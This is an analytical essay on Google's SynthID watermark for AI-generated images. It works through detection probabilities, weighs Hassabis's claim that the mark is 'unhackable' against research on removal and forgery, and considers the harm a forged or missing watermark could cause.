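In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, half are synthetic, and 60% of the synthetic ones carry a watermark. The detector finds 95% of watermarks and gives no false positives. These numbers are made up, since nobody knows the real shares. Of the 500 synthetic images, 300 have a mark and the detector finds 285. It finds no mark in the other 215 synthetic images or in any of the 500 real photographs. So an image with no detected mark still has a 215/715, or 0.30, probability of being synthetic, down from 0.50 before the check.

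In general, if *p* is the share of images that are synthetic, *a* the share of those that carry a mark and *d* the share of marks that the detector finds, then

$$P(\text{synthetic}\mid\text{no mark found})=\frac{p(1-ad)}{p(1-ad)+(1-p)}$$

The natural reply on Hassabis's side is that *a* is rising. With the other numbers unchanged, wider adoption has this effect:

| Synthetic images that carry a mark | Chance that an image with no detected mark is synthetic |
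|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.05 |

It's a good reply, because 200 of the 215 synthetic images with no detected watermark never had one, and the detector missed only 15. Even a perfect detector would lower the chance that an image with no detected watermark is synthetic only from 0.30 to 0.29, while raising adoption from 60% to 80% lowers it to 0.19. On these numbers, signing up OpenAI helped far more than any improvement to the decoder could.

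But *a* has to be the share for the kind of image someone is checking. People who plan to deceive have a reason to avoid the watermark that people making holiday cards with ChatGPT don't. If only 20% of the synthetic images that reach a fact-checker carry a mark, a clean result leaves the probability at 0.45, hardly better than no check. Adoption by big companies could raise the overall average to 90% without changing that probability much. Checking for the watermark would still catch careless deceivers, and in 2023 and early 2024 most misuse needed little technical skill. The California rule on hosting sites is aimed at the harder cases, but people will still have the models they have already downloaded.

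Platforms can undo the gain from adoption, because most viewers never upload anything to a detector and see only the labels that a site displays. Suppose every synthetic image had a watermark, but sites displayed a label for only half of the marks that a detector could find. For these viewers, an unlabelled image would be synthetic with probability 0.34. That is higher than in the first example, where adoption was only 60% but the person ran the check. This is the best argument for the automatic checks Hassabis called for in May.

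Google is also marking real photographs. Its Pixel 10 phone attaches Content Credentials to pictures as the camera takes them, and Meta has agreed to label such pictures on Instagram. A valid credential can show that a photograph is real, which a missing watermark can't. But credentials would also make genuine pictures without them, such as those from older phones, look more suspicious. If 30% of the real photographs in the first example had credentials, 350 real images would have neither a credential nor a watermark, alongside the same 215 synthetic ones. The chance that one of these unmarked images was synthetic would rise from 0.30 to 0.38.

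## Whether the watermark can be removed or forged

Hassabis made his strongest claim about SynthID's security at Cannes in June 2026, when he called it "robust, sort of unhackable", according to the transcript in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent*. A Chinese version of the talk, 凤凰网财经's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), softens this to roughly "basically very hard to break". The English transcript is more reliable here, because the Chinese phrase is a translator's reading of "sort of".

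He was also recalling what his team had decided three or four years earlier that it would need, so the phrase partly describes a design goal. But he said in the same sentence that they had created such a system, and he didn't say that it fell short.

His company, Google DeepMind, had been more careful. In its 2023 launch post, it acknowledged that the image watermark wasn't foolproof against extreme manipulation. In May 2024 it wrote that the text watermark "isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries" such as hackers, though it could make AI-generated content harder to misuse. In October 2025, eight months before Cannes, Gowal and colleagues at the company wrote, "Achieving perfect security is impossible". They had aimed to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

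### Everyday edits and deliberate attacks

SynthID-O's 99.98% detection rate is an average over random everyday edits, and an attacker doesn't choose edits at random. If one edit in a thousand defeated the detector, the average would still be 99.9%, but anyone who could find that edit would succeed every time. To train against such a person, engineers have to replace the average over edits in SynthID's training objective with the worst case:

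$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tau}\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\max_{\tau}\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\Big]$$

The first maximum stands for the best attempt to hide a watermark, and the second for the best attempt to make an unmarked picture look marked. The limit on visible change still applies. Gowal and colleagues describe the training this requires as "largely unsolved".

In 2023, Hassabis blurred the distinction between deliberate evasion and ordinary editing. ETCentric quotes him as saying that the watermark withstood things people might do "to try and get around normal, traditional, simple watermarks", but his examples were cropping and resizing, which people often do for innocent reasons.

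### What attackers want and what they know

People remove a watermark so that the detector will miss a synthetic picture, and forge one so that it will flag a picture the system didn't make. A forger may want to make a real photograph look synthetic or to falsely attribute an incriminating image to someone else. A watermark that is hard to remove can still be easy to copy. The operator can't solve both problems by adjusting the detection threshold, because a stricter threshold makes forgery harder but removal easier.

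Gowal and colleagues also sort attackers by what they know, from those who can only use the service from outside to those who have the trained encoder and decoder. Attacks are much easier for someone who has the same picture with and without its watermark. Google can keep such pairs private for its own images, but a company that watermarks its pictures with SynthID also has both versions. The partnerships with OpenAI and Nvidia therefore increased both the number of marked files and the number of places from which pairs could leak.

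The main defence against forgery is to tie each watermark to its picture. During training, the engineers penalised watermarks that still worked when moved to another picture. Gowal and colleagues explored a second check, in which Google stores a compact numerical fingerprint of each image it generates. A picture would then need both a valid watermark and a matching fingerprint to pass. A real photograph with a forged watermark should fail, because Google never generated it. But storage costs and false matches grow with the database, so Google would eventually have to delete old fingerprints.

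A public detector helps attackers because it shows them whether an attempt has worked. Google's daily limits slow down trial and error, and a yes-or-no answer reveals less than a precise score would. Hassabis wants sites and browsers to check everything automatically, but if every upload received a visible label, attackers could learn from the labels instead.

Google can update its decoder at any time, but it can't change the watermarks already in circulation, so a flaw in the encoder affects every file it has marked. The decoder must also still recognise old watermarks, so a forger could keep imitating an old version after Google had released a better one.

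### Secrecy and keys

Hassabis argued in 2023 that revealing how SynthID works would help hackers. The usual rule in cryptography, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is because designs leak and are hard to replace, while an operator can change a key quickly.

SynthID's text watermark follows the rule, with a public method and a secret key for each operator. The image watermark follows it only in part, because Google has published the method but the security depends on keeping the trained networks private. Gowal and colleagues say their main goal is to make attacks from outside impractical at scale, which they consider more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the networks. The networks would make a poor key because, if they leaked, Google would have to train a new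 encoder, get it to every partner, and keep the old decoder for existing files.

Hassabis was right that secrecy helps this kind of system. Gowal and colleagues write that removing the watermark becomes particularly easy once the models are open. But in arguing that secrecy helps, Hassabis admitted a weakness, which is hard to reconcile with calling the system "unhackable".

Keys protect better against forgery than against removal, because a forger has to reproduce a pattern that depends on the key, while someone removing the watermark only has to disturb it. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2024 that thoroughly rewriting or translating a text can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a *Nature* editorial that called removing a text watermark "comparatively easy for a determined individual", even though the method was by then well designed and the keys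 were secret.

### The doubts of 2023 and the impossibility argument

When SynthID launched, Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago told MIT Technology Review that few watermarks, if any, had stayed robust over time. About a month later, Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said of the existing systems, "We broke all of them," in *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, a Wired article reprinted by TRAILS. His team had also added false watermarks to real images.

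Feizi went further in The Verge, calling the problem "theoretically impossible to be solved reliably", according to UMD Department of Computer Science's *Watermarks Aren't the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*. His paper was more cautious and described a robust watermark as "challenging but not necessarily impossible". "All of them" also referred to published systems and didn't include SynthID, which only selected Google customers could use at the time.

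Hanlin Zhang and colleagues gave a more general argument that November in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They proved that, under two main assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without losing quality. These are that the attacker can judge whether an output is still a good response to the prompt, and that the attacker can make random changes with at least some fixed chance of preserving quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the theorem with its technical conditions, one of which is that a chain of such changes can lead from any good response to any other.

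An attacker who keeps making changes and rejects the bad results will wander among the good responses. After enough steps, the current response depends hardly at all on the first one. The watermark was in the first one, so the detector has almost nothing left to find. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{mark found after }t\text{ steps})\le\alpha+\delta_t$$

where *α* is the detector's false positive rate and *δ_t* measures how much the result still depends on the starting point after *t* steps. If *α* is 0.1% and *δ_t* has fallen to 1%, the detector will find the watermark at most 1.1% of the time. Making the detector more sensitive wouldn't help, because it would also flag more unmarked content.

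A defender can best dispute the second assumption, which Zhang and colleagues call "more subtle". It fails if a prompt has only one good answer, because any change then makes the answer worse. They reply that such an answer leaves no room for a watermark. That is fair, and SynthID has the same difficulty with a question about the capital of France.

A better objection for the defender is that the attack may take too many steps. The theorem shows that an attack exists, but it may be very slow if few paths connect one group of good responses to another. According to *Sandcastles in the Storm*, an attacker who insists on at least median quality succeeds at only about half the best achievable rate. The attack also produces a good response to the prompt that may be quite different from the original. That is a serious problem for someone who needs a particular face and scene, though hardly one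 for a propagandist who wants any convincing picture of a riot.

The assumption about judging quality has become more plausible since 2023. Zhang and colleagues could then get a model to assess text by asking it, but not pictures or sound. They expected this to change as models improved, and current models can assess pictures too. The theorem remains a good reason not to call any watermark unhackable, but it doesn't establish how hard SynthID is to remove today, and it doesn't apply to forgery.

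### Tests of SynthID itself

Gowal and colleagues describe attacking their own system to find weaknesses, but they published results only for everyday edits, and the public evidence on deliberate attacks comes from outsiders.

Weatherbed (2026) reported in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that a developer called Aloshdenny claimed in April 2026 to have found a way to strip SynthID from images and add it to others, and that Google denied the claim. In August 2026, *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a 100% success rate in removing SynthID, in a test of only 20 images.

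The developer conceded that he could not delete the watermark completely and had only confused the decoder. That may be enough for a deceiver, who only needs the detector to find nothing. But Weatherbed hadn't tried the tool, and Google's spokesperson said it was wrong to claim that it could "systematically remove" the watermark. Both accounts could be true if the tool works occasionally. The claim about adding watermarks is weaker still, since no independent test supports it.

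The MarkNull result is harder to dismiss. The attack succeeded on all 20 images tested, which is a small sample, but if the true success rate were below 86%, the chance of that happening would be under 5%. It is less certain whether those images were typical and whether the attack will still work after an update to Google's decoder. Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the watermarking method and had no access to the detector, so keeping the method secret or limiting daily checks offers little protection. They also proposed a way to recognise attacked images, so Google may be able to respond.

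SynthID can survive almost any accidental change to a picture and still fail when a specialist tries to remove it. A French report from August 2026, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to modification and compression.

### When a wrong result does harm

Many defenders of watermarking accept that specialists will beat it. Tom Goldstein, a colleague of Feizi's at Maryland, saw watermarks as harm reduction and told Wired in 2023, "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things." In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) judged watermarks more resistant to removal and forgery than other ways of identifying AI content, but accepted that a motivated person could degrade them. Even Aloshdenny thought SynthID was meant to "raise the cost of misuse high enough that most people don't bother".

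This is a good defence of the technology, especially since most of the misuse that Google's researchers catalogued in 2024 needed little technical skill. But removal doesn't have to stay difficult. One skilled person can build a removal tool that thousands of unskilled people then use, and the faster version of MarkNull takes half a second per image. TRAILS also quotes Bars Juhasz, co-founder of a company that helps people evade AI detectors, who said in 2023 that businesses like his could already offer quick removal. He had a service to sell, but his point about the market is plausible. SynthID will still catch the many people who don't know or don't care about the watermark.

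People can be misled if they treat a missing watermark as proof that a picture is real. iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) calls the public Detector a trap because it can give malicious people the best possible certificate of authenticity. If deceivers have removed every watermark, a clean result is no evidence that a picture is real, and anyone who relies on it gains unwarranted confidence.

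Other detection methods may not correct the mistake. Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said in 2023 that nobody thought watermarking alone would be enough, but that robust watermarks were part of the solution. By July 2026 he was saying that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had built to spot them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). This strengthens the case for watermarks, which don't depend on a fake looking wrong, but it also leaves investigators with less to fall back on when a watermark is missing or forged.

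Forgery does a different kind of damage, because it makes a positive result less trustworthy. Keep *p*, *a* and *d* from the formula for images with no detected mark, and let *h* be the share of real images in which the detector finds a watermark, through error or forgery. Then

$$P(\text{synthetic}\mid\text{mark found})=\frac{p\,ad}{p\,ad+(1-p)h}$$

With half the images synthetic, 60% of those marked and 95% of the marks detectable, the results are:

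| Real images with a detected mark | Chance that an image with a detected mark is synthetic |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 30% | 66% |

The first row is probably more accurate for the internet as a whole, since hardly anyone has a reason to forge a watermark on a holiday photograph. The lower rows could apply to the few pictures that a government, company or campaign badly wants to discredit.

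CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump initially suggested that the missile might have belonged to another country, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was American. If someone added a forged SynthID watermark to a copy of such a video, anyone who wanted to dismiss it could cite a result from Google's own Detector as evidence that it was AI-generated. The person who filmed it could respond with the original file, ideally one with Content Credentials from the camera, but by then the false result might have spread much further than the correction would.
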